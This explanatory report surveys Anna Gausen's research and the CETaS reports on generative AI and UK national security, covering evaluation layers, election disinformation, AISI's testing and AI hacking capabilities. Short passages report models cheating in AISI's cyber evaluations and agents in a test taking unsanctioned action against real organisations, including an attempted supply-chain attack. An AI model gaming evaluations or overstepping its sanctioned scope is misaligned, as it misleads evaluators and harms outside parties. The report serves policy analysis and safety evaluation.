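# Anna Gausen's recommendations on generative AI and UK national security

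## Who Anna Gausen is and how the two reports were written

Anna Gausen researches how AI systems affect the people who use them. She co-wrote two publications on national security and generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. The first is *The Rapid Rise of Generative AI*, by Janjeva, Harris and colleagues (2023). The second, *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities* (July 2024), is about how to spot when misuse becomes much more dangerous. Both come from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), a research centre at the Alan Turing Institute. Their advice is for the UK government, its intelligence agencies and the AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems. By December 2025 Gausen was working at AISI.

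### Gausen's other research

Gausen did her doctoral research at Imperial College London, and the Safe and Trusted AI Centre for Doctoral Training lists her in its 2020 cohort. She studied how recommendation algorithms, which decide what people see on social media, affect misinformation and polarisation. She worked mostly with agent-based models, in which the researcher creates a population of simulated users, gives them rules for how they behave, and runs the simulation to see what spreads. In a 2021 workshop paper with Wayne Luk and Ce Guo, she used this method to compare countermeasures against fake news, and in a 2022 article she used it to study the consequences of the goals a platform sets for its algorithm.

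In July 2024, the same three researchers took this work further in *An approach to sociotechnical transparency of social media algorithms using agent-based modelling*. They calibrated a model with data from X, formerly Twitter, to see which signals X's algorithm favours on a given topic. They used "sociotechnical transparency" to mean explaining an algorithm together with its users and surroundings. The 2023 report takes much the same view of testing AI.

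According to her profile page, *Anna Gausen*, she also modelled disinformation at the company Logically AI, focusing on the tactics of the people who spread it, and she founded Accessible AI, a project to make AI easier for outsiders to understand and criticise.

At Microsoft Research, Gausen studied workplace tools that extract knowledge from a company's files and present it to staff. *A Framework for Exploring the Consequences of AI-Mediated Enterprise Knowledge Access* (Gausen, Mitra and Lindley, 2023) links a broad consequence of these tools to the specific software mechanism that produces it, and then to a risk for workers' value, power or wellbeing. It deliberately leaves out system failures and focuses on harm from systems that work. For example, if a system rates people's expertise by counting the documents they have written, staff have a reason to write documents to raise their rating,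 and experience they never wrote down stops being visible. The framework is based on a literature review and two workshops with colleagues, so it is a guide to what could go wrong more than evidence of how often it does.

Her research at AISI is experimental. In a 2025 talk, *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen summarised her team's trials with nearly 100,000 people. In one, 16,000 people played games that gave them an incentive to hide information from a partner if the partner was an AI, and the AI systems were better than humans at extracting that information. Another measured persuasion among 77,000 people. Gausen reported that frontier models, the most advanced ones, increased persuasion by 12 to 16 percentage points, and that extra training brought small open models up to the same level. AISI says the study was published in *Science* on 4 December 2025. In the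 third trial, the team followed 3,500 people for a month and found that they sought more companionship from AI even as they enjoyed it less.

The talk is also the clearest public statement of her own views. Gausen thinks that AI's influence on people is urgent and under-researched, and that the usual automated tests measure only part of it. A test can find a persuasive argument in a model's output, but the argument's effect depends on who reads it and what they already believed. She therefore prefers randomised trials with real people. She also worries that developers who train models on users' short-term preferences may be selecting for features that harm those users later. A parlour game is much milder than fraud, and linking these results to real-world harm still requires evidence, as Gausen acknowledged when she called the understanding of causal links immature.

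### How the 2023 report was made

CETaS exists to inform UK security policy. A steering committee of policymakers and practitioners guides its choice of subjects, according to Safe and Trusted AI CDT's *Anna Gausen co-authors research paper* (2024). CETaS has close ties to the agencies it writes for. For example, the chief data scientist of GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, co-wrote a CETaS article on language models in July 2023. The 2023 report's recommendations go to named bodies, including AISI, the Home Office, the National Cyber Security Centre and the Electoral Commission.

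Five people wrote the report, and its positions belong to all of them. Ardi Janjeva was a research associate at CETaS, Alexander Harris and Sarah Mercer worked in the Turing Institute's defence and security programme, and Alexander Kasprzyk is a mathematician at the University of Nottingham. Gausen was still a doctoral student on a placement at the institute.

Most of the evidence comes from interviews. Between June and September 2023, the team spoke to 50 people from government, industry, universities and civil society, individually or in focus groups. The team picked the first participants for their expertise and found others through their suggestions. In October, CETaS held a closed half-day workshop on terrorism and large language models (LLMs), the text-generating models behind products such as ChatGPT. A literature review covered the technology's history, its risks and the available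 policy responses.

The report also has two technical case studies. In the first, the team tried a freely available program that uses an LLM to search the web and compile a dossier on a named person. Using it required no coding skill. It detected some of its own mistakes, but did not detect that one of two conflicting follower counts was years out of date. The team then asked for a phishing email to Alan Turing. The program wrote a polite wartime request for his work on Enigma and named Sir Charles Babbage, who died in 1871, as a referee. The second case study reused an existing project in which LLM-driven characters lived in a simulated village. Their routines looked mostly plausible, but one character was working in the library and having lunch in the café at the same time. Janjeva and colleagues concluded that such systems were better suited to assisting people than to directing anything,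 at least in the short to medium term.

They acknowledged that nobody on the team had dedicated legal expertise, which restricted what they could say about the legal status of generative AI. This matters because they went on to recommend adapting existing law ahead of writing AI-specific legislation. The interviews also have limits. Participants spoke anonymously and in a personal capacity, which is probably the only way to get security officials to talk. But the findings often describe what "many" or "most" interviewees felt, and a reader cannot tell whether that means 26 people or 45, or whether the interviewees all knew each other.

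### Bletchley and the AI Safety Institute

The authors were finishing the report as the UK hosted the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. They called China's attendance a diplomatic coup. Around the time of the summit, the government turned its Frontier AI Taskforce into AISI. The new institute's three functions were to evaluate advanced AI systems, do basic safety research, and help governments and others exchange information. It was not a regulator and could not set government rules.

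Leading developers promised to let government agencies test new models before release. Janjeva and colleagues welcomed this, but asked which companies counted as leading, whether the testers would have enough expertise, and whether the promise covered updates to a model already on the market, as when ChatGPT gained the ability to handle images and speech. Some of these questions never got a firm answer in law. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that ministers created AISI without legislation, and that no one is obliged to tell Parliament or the public when a developer refuses access before release.

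The summit also intensified an argument about which dangers of AI deserved attention. Some people feared what future frontier models might do. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, had signed a statement from the Center for AI Safety that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Others thought such talk drew attention away from harm already under way. Days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including the Trades Union Congress, complained in an open letter to the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that the event had marginalised the workers and communities AI affected most. The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson raised a related objection in a *Science* article, "AI safety on whose terms?" Janjeva and colleagues cited the article when they wrote that purely technical testing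 cannot establish whether a system is safe.

The argument continued after Bletchley. In February 2025 the government renamed AISI the AI Security Institute, and techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) describes a strengthened focus on security risks. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that the change removed civil society's concerns from the institute's scope. That seems too strong. AISI tracks dangerous capabilities such as self-replication, where the success rate on its tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But it also reports on AI's wider effects on society, and Gausen's companionship trial came after the renaming. The complaint is stronger as a point about who gets a say in the institute's priorities.

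### Old threats, amplified

The 2023 report is closer to the present-harms side, though its authors reached that position from a security perspective. Their central claim is that generative AI mostly amplifies existing threats. Fraud, disinformation and child sexual abuse material all predate the technology, but it makes them faster and cheaper to produce, so they can reach more people. Janjeva and colleagues hoped this view would reduce "unwarranted hysteria" and direct effort to the areas where AI makes the most difference.

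This is a sensible guide to where to look, but it is much less useful for judging how bad things could get, since almost any catastrophe, including a pandemic, can count as an old threat amplified. Janjeva and colleagues discussed an experiment by Soice and colleagues at MIT, in which students with no scientific training questioned chatbots for an hour and got the names of four potential pandemic pathogens and advice on how to obtain them. Soice and colleagues expected LLMs to make such pathogens widely accessible. Janjeva and colleagues replied that a novice would not know what to ask or which answers to believe, and that handling pathogens takes specialised, hands-on skill. Their reply depends on how much help a model can give, which changes with each generation.

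To organise the hostile uses, they borrowed a division into digital, physical and political security from a 2018 report by Miles Brundage and colleagues.

Digital security covers cyberattacks, fraud and AI-generated abuse images. The interviewees agreed most clearly about fraud. Fraudsters used to choose between a few careful scams and many crude ones, but generative AI lets them run many careful ones. Another fear was that AI-generated abuse images would lead police to spend scarce time on children who do not exist and miss a real child in danger. The authors expected AI to help mainly less skilled cyberattackers. They left open whether it would produce wholly new kinds of attack, which they considered the most serious long-term worry. Their expectation about less skilled attackers now looks dated. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reports that by 2026 AISI had documented models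 completing security tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years' experience.

Physical security covers instructions for weapons, radicalisation and terrorism. The main case is Jaswant Singh Chail, who broke into Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion he had created on the chatbot app Replika, and it had encouraged him. Even so, Janjeva and colleagues doubted that chatbots would soon replace the trusted human contact with whom radicalisation usually starts, and thought extremists would find AI more useful for propaganda. The case shows how loose the categories are. The chatbot persuaded Chail, and persuasion would otherwise belong under political security, but the case counts as physical because he took a crossbow to Windsor Castle.

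Political security covers disinformation, election interference and state control of information. Interviewees raised disinformation more often than any other risk, and the authors cited the fake recordings of politicians' voices that circulated before Slovakia's election in September 2023. They distinguished between making false content, which generative AI helps with, and distributing it, which still requires accounts, networks and an audience. One government interviewee said that states planning such campaigns "do not need generative AI".

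The report also makes the less conventional claim that security officials should worry as seriously about people who mean no harm as about adversaries. It uses the term "improper AI adoption" for the unsuitable or misguided use of AI, often out of fear of being left behind. This could happen in critical infrastructure, in public services, in companies that rely on unchecked code, or at home. Many interviewees rated such accidental risks above the threat from hostile states and lone attackers, and one with experience as a developer expected accidents to cause the worst catastrophes in the long run. The Microsoft study also looked at unintended harm.

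The evidence on improper adoption is thinner than the evidence on hostile use, and the topic gets only five of the 23 pages in the chapter on risk. The authors cited mushroom-foraging guides, probably written by ChatGPT, that mixed up safe and deadly species, and Amnesty International's use of AI-generated pictures of police brutality in Colombia that showed the flag's colours in the wrong order. Their most serious example was the Post Office scandal, in which more than 700 British postmasters faced prosecution largely on evidence from a faulty accounting system called Horizon. But Horizon was not an AI system, the foraging guides are a matter of consumer safety, and the pictures mainly embarrassed a charity. In each case people relied on a computer's output without checking it properly. The same mistake could plausibly lead to a security failure, but in 2023 that was still a forecast.

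## Testing AI systems together with their users and surroundings

Janjeva and colleagues asked AISI to prioritise socio-technical evaluation, which means testing an AI system together with its users and the society around it, not just the model alone. AISI has since done a good deal of this. Janjeva and colleagues also wanted a central register of model and system cards, which describe an AI system, its tests, its limits and its intended uses. Officials in any department could then look up a system before deciding whether to use it. There is no public sign of such a register.

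### The three layers

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out the method in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), which sorts safety tests into three layers. The capability layer covers what a system can produce, the human interaction layer covers what happens to people who use the system or see its output, and the systemic layer covers the effects on institutions, the economy and the environment once the system is in wide use. For example, a capability test can show that a chatbot makes things up, but whether that misleads anyone depends on who reads the answer and whether the product carries a warning. Any damage to public knowledge depends on factors such as the state of the press.

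This approach draws on safety engineering. Engineers in hazardous industries used to check how each component could fail, then judge the whole plant by those checks. That works badly where software and people interact freely, because their interaction can cause harm even when no part has failed. Gausen's framework at Microsoft started from much the same idea and looked only at harm from tools that worked.

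Weidinger and colleagues also gathered every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023. Most tested capability, and they described tests of human interaction and systemic impact as rare. CREST, a UK centre for research on security threats, later put the shares at 85.6% for capability, 5.3% for human interaction and 9.1% for systemic impact. It cited no source beside these figures, but they fit the original description. They are more precise than the collection justifies, since it was never meant to be complete, but a few missed studies would not explain so large an imbalance. Three quarters of the tests dealt with text, while only four tests dealt with audio and none with video, a gap that matters to anyone worried about cloned voices and faked recordings.

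### Sixteen tests for election disinformation

Janjeva and colleagues argued that each threat to national security needs testing at all three layers, and they worked through one example, political disinformation. Weidinger and colleagues had already written a case study on misinformation, which includes honest error. Because disinformation is deliberate, Janjeva and colleagues added tests of how useful a system would be to someone running a disinformation campaign. Their list has seven tests of capability, three of human interaction and six of systemic conditions.

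| Layer | Test | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Factuality | How often the output is true, or traceable to a reliable source |
| Capability | Credibility | How realistic the output is |
| Capability | Narrative reiteration | Ability to produce many items on one theme, such as memes denying climate change |
| Capability | Narrative seeding | Ability to add new claims to an existing conspiracy theory |
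| Capability | Content manipulation | Ability to rewrite a real article or video to support a different view |
| Capability | Personalisation | Ability to tailor messages to a person or group |
| Capability | Dishonest anthropomorphism | Whether a chatbot gives false signs of being human |
| Human interaction | Deception | Whether people can tell synthetic content from real content |
| Human interaction | Persuasion | Whether the content shifts attitudes, beliefs or behaviour |
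| Human interaction | Reliance on a human operator | How much skilled prompting good output requires |
| Systemic | Public trust | How far people trust traditional media |
| Systemic | Availability | How easily the public can get capable models, especially open ones |
| Systemic | Identification | How reliably anyone can spot synthetic media |
| Systemic | Prevalence | How much synthetic media circulates on election topics |
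| Systemic | Pollution | Whether a flood of synthetic media distorts apparent public opinion |
| Systemic | Feasibility | How easily interference could change the result, given, for example, the likely margin |

A small group that wants to keep people from voting in one constituency could ask an LLM for 500 posts, in the voices of local residents, complaining that the council has moved polling day. If the model writes them all in minutes, varies the tone and mentions real streets, it would look dangerous on capability tests.

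The risk is less clear at the human interaction layer. Most readers think real people wrote the posts, but many have a polling card at home with the correct date on it, and few of the others would change their plans because of a stranger's annoyed post. The group doesn't know the town either, so someone has to check the posts for mistakes.

Then the group has to reach voters. Its accounts are new and have almost no followers. The platform notices that they all appeared in the same week and post at the same times, so it removes most of them. Janjeva and colleagues pointed out that work against disinformation usually looks for this sort of behaviour rather than at content, so better writing gives the group little protection. The council issues a correction. Perhaps a few dozen people stay at home, far fewer than the sitting MP's majority of 8,000.

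The same posts from the same model could decide the seat if the majority were 30 votes, the local paper had closed, and the group had hijacked a popular local figure's account the night before the vote. The model's capability scores would be identical in both cases.

### Evidence from the 2024 elections

Colleagues at the Turing Institute soon ran tests at the first two layers. In *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues (2024) took the role of someone trying to disrupt a British election. They built 2,200 malicious prompts, called DisElect. Half concerned false voting information, such as the claim that a library card counts as voter ID. Most of the other half concerned claims about 50 named MPs, such as an arrest for drug possession. The prompts covered a whole campaign, from the original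 news story to the fake account, its posts and the replies.

The team gave the prompts to 13 LLMs released between 2019 and April 2024. Only three explicitly refused more than a tenth of the prompts in any category. Models that refused malicious prompts generally also refused some of 50 innocent questions about elections, and they were more likely to refuse to write as a right-wing voter than as a left-wing one.

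In the second part of the study, 2,340 people in the UK judged whether pieces of text came from a person or a machine. Each participant saw one model's output mixed with an equal amount of human writing. For nine of the 13 models, participants on average labelled more than half of the AI text as human. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, had the highest rate, at 62%. This test covers only part of the human interaction layer, because a post that passes as human may not persuade anyone.

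CETaS studied the 2024 elections themselves. Stockwell, in *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute (RGE 11)*, told MPs in January 2025 that it had found no conclusive evidence that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected any result. He gave two main reasons. AI content was scarce compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and people who consumed deepfakes often agreed with them already. Carter, in *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*, reports that CETaS confirmed only 16 viral cases during the UK general election. The American campaign had far more, though still a moderate number, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections* (2024).

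So models could write the material, readers often could not spot it, and the results apparently did not change. The three layers allow for this combination, and it is the best evidence so far that capability tests alone would have overstated the danger. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because a count of confirmed viral cases includes only the fakes that somebody caught, and DisElect suggests that people would often miss ordinary AI-written posts. CETaS had also published advice on the threat it was assessing.

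Some of the damage would not show up in vote counts. Stockwell described a candidate who received online abuse because his profile picture looked edited with AI and people wrongly concluded that he did not exist. Deepfake pornography depicted women politicians. The threat has since changed, and *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025) covers attempts to reduce turnout and to corrupt the data that chatbots draw on.

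### The case for testing the model first

Researchers can easily run the same set of prompts on each new model to compare systems and follow trends, whereas they cannot rerun an election with a different chatbot. Prompt tests are also quick. AISI's *Our Research Agenda* (May 2025) describes a suite of more than 80 automated cyber tests that it can run rapidly before a model comes out. Testing before release is important because many systemic effects appear only afterwards, and nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

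Capability tests can also rule out dangers, though a high score is much harder to interpret. If a model cannot do something harmful even with expert help, it matters much less who might ask it to. AISI has published a template for arguing on these grounds that a system is safe because it lacks offensive cyber skills.

The wider method also has problems. Janjeva and colleagues did not run their 16 tests and left putting them into practice to future work. They set no thresholds and gave no rule for combining the results, so an official with all 16 results would still not know whether to worry. Some of the tests also suit the purpose poorly. Factuality measures a system's mistakes, but a propagandist wants falsehoods on request, which a very accurate model might still supply. Public trust and the likely margin of victory would be the same for every model, so they measure a country's exposure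 more than a system's risk. Measuring prevalence and pollution requires a reliable way to identify synthetic media, but Janjeva and colleagues explain in the same report that tools for detecting AI-written text are unreliable.

One government interviewee quoted in the report said that AI lacks a "foundational measurement theory". Bridge engineers know how to test the parts and what the measurements imply for the whole structure. Nobody yet knows how to do this for an AI system, or can tell a legislator what score on an explainability scale a safe system should have.

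This is a fair objection to socio-technical evaluation, but it also applies to capability tests, which can give wrong results even when they are repeatable. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. It also found that raising the limit on the computing power an AI agent may use during a test changes the agent's measured ability, and even how fast the field appears to be advancing.

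### Measuring how much AI helps

Perhaps the most useful work since 2023 has been uplift studies, which fall between the two approaches. In an uplift study, one group of people uses an AI system and another uses only the internet to do the same task, and researchers compare the results. This tests people and the model together but still produces a number.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes one such study, in which people without a scientific background wrote laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Participants using frontier models had 4.7 times higher odds of producing a feasible plan than those using only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). This large effect weakens the 2023 report's assurance that novices would not know what to ask. However, the study assessed only written plans. AISI has confirmed in the laboratory that some AI-written protocols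 work, but a beginner may still be unable to follow a protocol that works for trained staff.

AISI's research agenda proposed similar comparisons for cyberattacks and crime. In its earlier, much simpler crime tests, AISI sent a model a single written request, such as one for advice on hiding embezzlement from auditors, and graded whether the model gave substantial help. AISI acknowledged that this measured only compliance, and only in text. In 2026 it published a method for measuring how much text-based models can help in three complex fraud and cybercrime scenarios, which is closer to how a criminal would use such a model.

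Uplift studies take longer than automated tests, and they assume that a person is in charge. That assumption starts to fail with autonomous agents, which plan and act with little human involvement, so the 2023 test of "reliance on a human operator" may become the most informative of the 16. AISI saw this in 2026, when AI agents in a routine evaluation of cyber capabilities took sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations outside the test. AISI later examined why the model Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means compromising software or services that others rely on. It has since tightened the security of its test environment.

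AISI now works at all three layers, though unevenly. Its capability tests cover cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, autonomy, and the strength of developers' safeguards. At the human interaction layer, it has run the uplift studies and the trials of persuasion and companionship that Gausen presented. Its systemic work is more monitoring than testing. For example, AISI found that over a third of UK citizens had used AI for emotional support or social interaction, and it has analysed 177,000 tools built for AI agents to see what tasks people give the agents. Such monitoring is useful background for policy, but it would be hard to use in deciding whether a particular model is safe to release.

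### Staff, computing power and access

Janjeva and colleagues thought the UK could not lead on evaluation without large improvements in computing power, data and staff. One academic told them to forget about "AI superpower" talk until the government paid its technologists properly.

AISI has done better on staffing than they might have expected. It reported just over 30 technical researchers in May 2024 and now has over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with attracting top talent on less than private-sector pay. AISI also describes its funding and computing resources as substantial. Beaumont (2025), in *Our 2025 year in review*, reports a partnership with Google DeepMind that includes shared data access. Beaumont is AISI's director and so not a neutral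 source, but the volume of published work supports the general picture.

Access to models is a much weaker point. The voluntary testing that developers promised at Bletchley worked reasonably well at first. In late 2024 AISI and its American counterpart published the results of joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. By December 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 frontier systems.

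On 25 September 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that AISI would not get to test the two companies' new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit one. The cause seems to have been a US government request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), citing the Telegraph, reports that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with AISI before release, and that it had reversed this decision by 11 October.

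Janjeva and colleagues had wondered which governments would help AISI with the testing, but the greater risk turned out to be that one of them would obstruct it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that AISI has no legal power to compel companies to share models and relies on their goodwill. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes its position as delicate as calls for regulation grow. A legal duty to share models would help with a reluctant company, but it is less clear that it would help against the American government, since a company caught between British law and that government could release its model in Britain later.

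AISI tests models after release as well as before, and it needs nobody's permission to test an open one. In July 2026, for example, it and its American counterpart published a joint assessment of the cyber skills of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Testing after release also has its own value, because a model's abilities can grow once it is in use. Outside programmers build software around a model that lets it use tools and break a task into steps. In late 2024 the best such additions raised success rates on a standard programming test by almost 40%. Janjeva and colleagues were therefore right to ask whether the Bletchley promise covered updates, but their question was too narrow, because testing each new version that a developer issues would still miss improvements made by other people.

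The 2023 report also recommended making the process open enough for the public to trust its conclusions. AISI's record on this is mixed. It publishes a lot, including results for named models and an account of its own security incident. But it withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse, and its trends report combines results without comparing particular developers. There are good reasons for secrecy about a test involving dangerous viruses, but it means outsiders have to take some of the most important findings on trust.

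### Shared tools, outside auditors and the register

Janjeva and colleagues wanted the UK to promote shared evaluation tools internationally and to help develop independent auditors who could add to governments' capacity. The work on shared tools has gone well. AISI released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use in 2024, and Beaumont reports that governments, companies and academics worldwide now use it. Ten other countries have set up similar institutes, often with British help. An international network of these bodies ran a joint exercise on AI agents in 2025, covering fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information, and met in Seoul in 2026 to continue work on best practice. Its published summaries still refer to "open questions" in measurement, so the theory that the interviewee found missing in 2023 does not yet exist.

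AI auditing is still less developed than aviation oversight, which the 2023 report used as a comparison. Common standards let aircraft land safely all over the world, and aviation authorities can ground an aircraft. AISI cannot stop a release, and it calls itself an independent technical partner to AI companies, which is a different job from an auditor's. Shared software makes it easier for outsiders to check a developer's results, if the developer gives them access. Janjeva and colleagues also warned against relying on Silicon Valley for expertise. AISI has reduced that dependence by hiring its own experts, but it still depends on the companies for early access to their models.

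AISI has not announced a register in its public list of posts, which runs from February 2024 to October 2026, though the government could have an internal one that it has not publicised. The idea was modest and probably cheap. An official who wanted a tool to summarise case files, for example, could check what the developer had tested and whether the intended uses included anything similar, so each department would not have to start again.

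The register's value would depend on its cards. The recommendation does not specify who would write them or keep them up to date, and if developers did, the register would contain only what they chose to test and disclose. Weidinger and colleagues found that the evaluations published with major model launches were mainly capability tests. From cards based on such tests, an official would learn a fair amount about the model but very little about how it would work when used by busy caseworkers. To be of much use, the register would need to include results from trials inside government with the staff who would use the system.

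## Watching for the point at which misuse becomes more dangerous

The same LLM can be worthless to one criminal and very useful to another. In *Evaluating Malicious Generative AI Capabilities*, Janjeva, Mercer and colleagues (2024) argued that the danger from a model depends partly on what malicious people want, how ready they are to adopt a new tool, and the circumstances they work in. Evaluators therefore need intelligence about real criminal and terrorist methods as well as test scores. This is good advice, but events in 2026 showed that evidence of what attackers are doing tends to arrive late. In biology, it could arrive with the first attack.

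### Who would use it, and for what

The 2024 paper combines published research with the views of government practitioners. It covers three kinds of misuse: malicious code, radicalisation, and weapon instruction and attack planning. Gausen and her co-authors looked at how far malicious actors had already adopted generative AI, what was preventing wider adoption, and how they might use it in future.

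The user matters because different groups may want different things from a chatbot. At the workshop CETaS held for the 2023 report, one participant said that jihadist groups care about authenticity and would not easily let a chatbot speak for them, whereas for the extreme right the message may matter more than who owns it. Janjeva and colleagues added that some groups might prefer to use AI for routine tasks, such as vetting people who want to join a closed channel. A test of the chatbot's persuasiveness would miss these differences because it would produce the same score for every group.

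Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) made a similar case about hacking in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*. They argued that a risk assessment has to consider whether attackers would adopt a model and how much damage they could do with it, as well as how skilled the model is.

This information is hard to get. An evaluator would want to know which tools a ransomware gang already pays for, where its attacks usually fail, and whether its members trust software they did not write. Police and intelligence agencies know some of this, but sharing it can expose a source. In its summary of the paper, CREST called for developers, evaluators and the national security community to work together, but this is hard to arrange.

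### Inflection points

The paper's central idea is the inflection point, a change after which risk rises much faster. This could be a technical breakthrough, a new regulation, or a new way of using an existing model.

CREST gives examples of AI capabilities that could make misuse more dangerous. For malicious code, these are writing sophisticated malware autonomously, cooperating in malicious teams and using advanced programming tools. For radicalisation, they are greater social awareness and persuasive power, and a better ability to look things up, which would let an extremist tailor a message to its reader. For weapons and attack planning, they are adapting to the user's situation, working with specialised AI tools and automating targeting. Social changes could add to the risk. For example, people who grow up relying on AI may gradually lose technical skills.

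This is a good list of things to watch, but it would be hard to use as a warning system because most of the items are abilities that improve gradually, and the list gives no level at which any of them becomes dangerous. Even a measured increase in persuasion, like the one in Gausen's later trials, does not show whether AI has reached the inflection point for radicalisation. A chatbot with more social awareness will also help charities raise money, so outsiders may mistake an inflection point for extremists for an ordinary product improvement.

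### The monitoring proposals

The 2023 report had already recommended closer monitoring of terrorism, biochemical weapons, child sexual abuse images and voice cloning.

Janjeva and colleagues wanted the Home Office and Counter Terrorism Policing to commission research on terrorism, including a framework showing which stages of radicalisation and recruitment generative AI affects. They also wanted rigorous categories before any new legislation. There is little data because so few people become radicalised, and the cases known in 2023 were minor, such as AI-made images in racist chat channels and posters from pro-al-Qaeda outlets.

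Researchers have since documented more misuse. GNET, a research network on extremism and technology, notes that the Khorasan branch of Islamic State used AI-generated news bulletins to claim attacks in March and May 2024. One of CREST's categories of harm covers material that spreads distrust without directly urging terrorism. For example, less than three hours after the Southport murders on 29 July 2024, an X account posted an AI-generated image of knife-wielding men in traditional Muslim dress outside Parliament, next to a crying child. The post got about 900,000 views.

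These cases fit the 2023 report's prediction that extremists would find AI more useful for propaganda than for recruitment. Jonathan Hall, the government's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, was more sceptical and, according to Computer Weekly, considered the level of the threat "purely theoretical" without further evidence of use. The bulletins are evidence of use, but because a group can make a news bulletin without AI, they are weak evidence that AI has made anyone more dangerous.

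For biological weapons, Janjeva and colleagues proposed adding generative AI to the Bio Threats Radar, a real-time monitoring system that the government had planned without mentioning generative AI. The nearest later step is the AI Biosecurity Lab, which the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) describes as a non-profit organisation with £100 million from the government and up to £200 million in computing, model access and support from OpenAI and Anthropic. One of its first tasks is to detect emerging biological threats earlier. The announcement does not mention the radar. The lab will mainly use AI to look for biological threats, whereas Janjeva and colleagues wanted officials to monitor AI as a possible source of them. The lab would be an awkward choice for monitoring AI because up to two thirds of its backing comes from two AI developers.

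The proposal on abuse images was the most original. British police already have a database of known images, but offenders with a generator can keep producing new ones. Janjeva and colleagues suggested that the National Crime Agency and INTERPOL build a database of the models that offenders use, which might eventually help software detect the use of those models. Offenders exchange the models as files, whose legal status was then unclear. The database would work best for models adapted to produce abuse images. It would be less useful when offenders get round the filters on general image generators, because knowing that an image came from a popular generator would help the police very little.

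Experts disagreed about whether voice cloning was already good enough to be dangerous. Some interviewees considered the technical problem effectively solved. Another asked whom the voice had to convince, since a clone might fool a distressed relative on the phone but not someone examining the recording forensically. For fraud, fooling the relative is what matters. Janjeva and colleagues found no reliable way to measure this, so they recommended bringing together audio specialists to assess voice mimicry across accents and languages, and perhaps to develop proper tests. AISI now lists realistic synthetic audio, images and video among its main concerns about criminal misuse, including fakes that criminals could use while interacting with a victim.

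### Forecasts about hacking

In 2023 Janjeva and colleagues left open whether generative AI would enable wholly new kinds of cyberattack. The UK government's *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, from October 2023, was more specific. It rated generative AI "unlikely" to fully automate hacking by 2025, which means a 25 to 35% chance on the document's own scale. The government also expected criminals to be less successful at creating new malware, and described experiments in finding software flaws and evading detection as much less mature than AI-written phishing. Like Janjeva and colleagues, it expected AI mostly to amplify existing risks. It also made the broad prediction that unanticipated threats would almost certainly emerge.

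CETaS returned to the subject in June 2024 with *Generative AI in Cybersecurity*. Mercer and Watson (2024) found no noticeable rise in detections of new malware since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. They concluded that LLMs could not yet create working malware or find and exploit software flaws on their own, and that AI-generated code would have limited impact in the near term. They also doubted that the current type of model could ever fully reason or understand context.

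Two years later much of this was out of date. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. Computer Weekly's *Cyber experts take an optimistic view of AI-powered hacking* adds that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in real systems, though the director of CETaS was still optimistic. AISI's tests suggest that Annex B was right about 2025, but only by a few months.

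On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into Zero Energy, its hardest simulated network, in every completed run and without human help. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never managed it. AISI built its newer simulations in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of GCHQ that advises on protecting British networks. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Zero Energy had been through a security design review and contained no planted way in, so the models had to find their own. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

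The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards against hacking, so the results do not apply to the versions the public can use. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

The lack of defenders is probably the most important of these. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, gives the model a perfect score for simulated network attacks but only 52% for evading detection, compared with 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that can get into an unmonitored network might well be detected in a monitored one. Irregular also saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, but still thought offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

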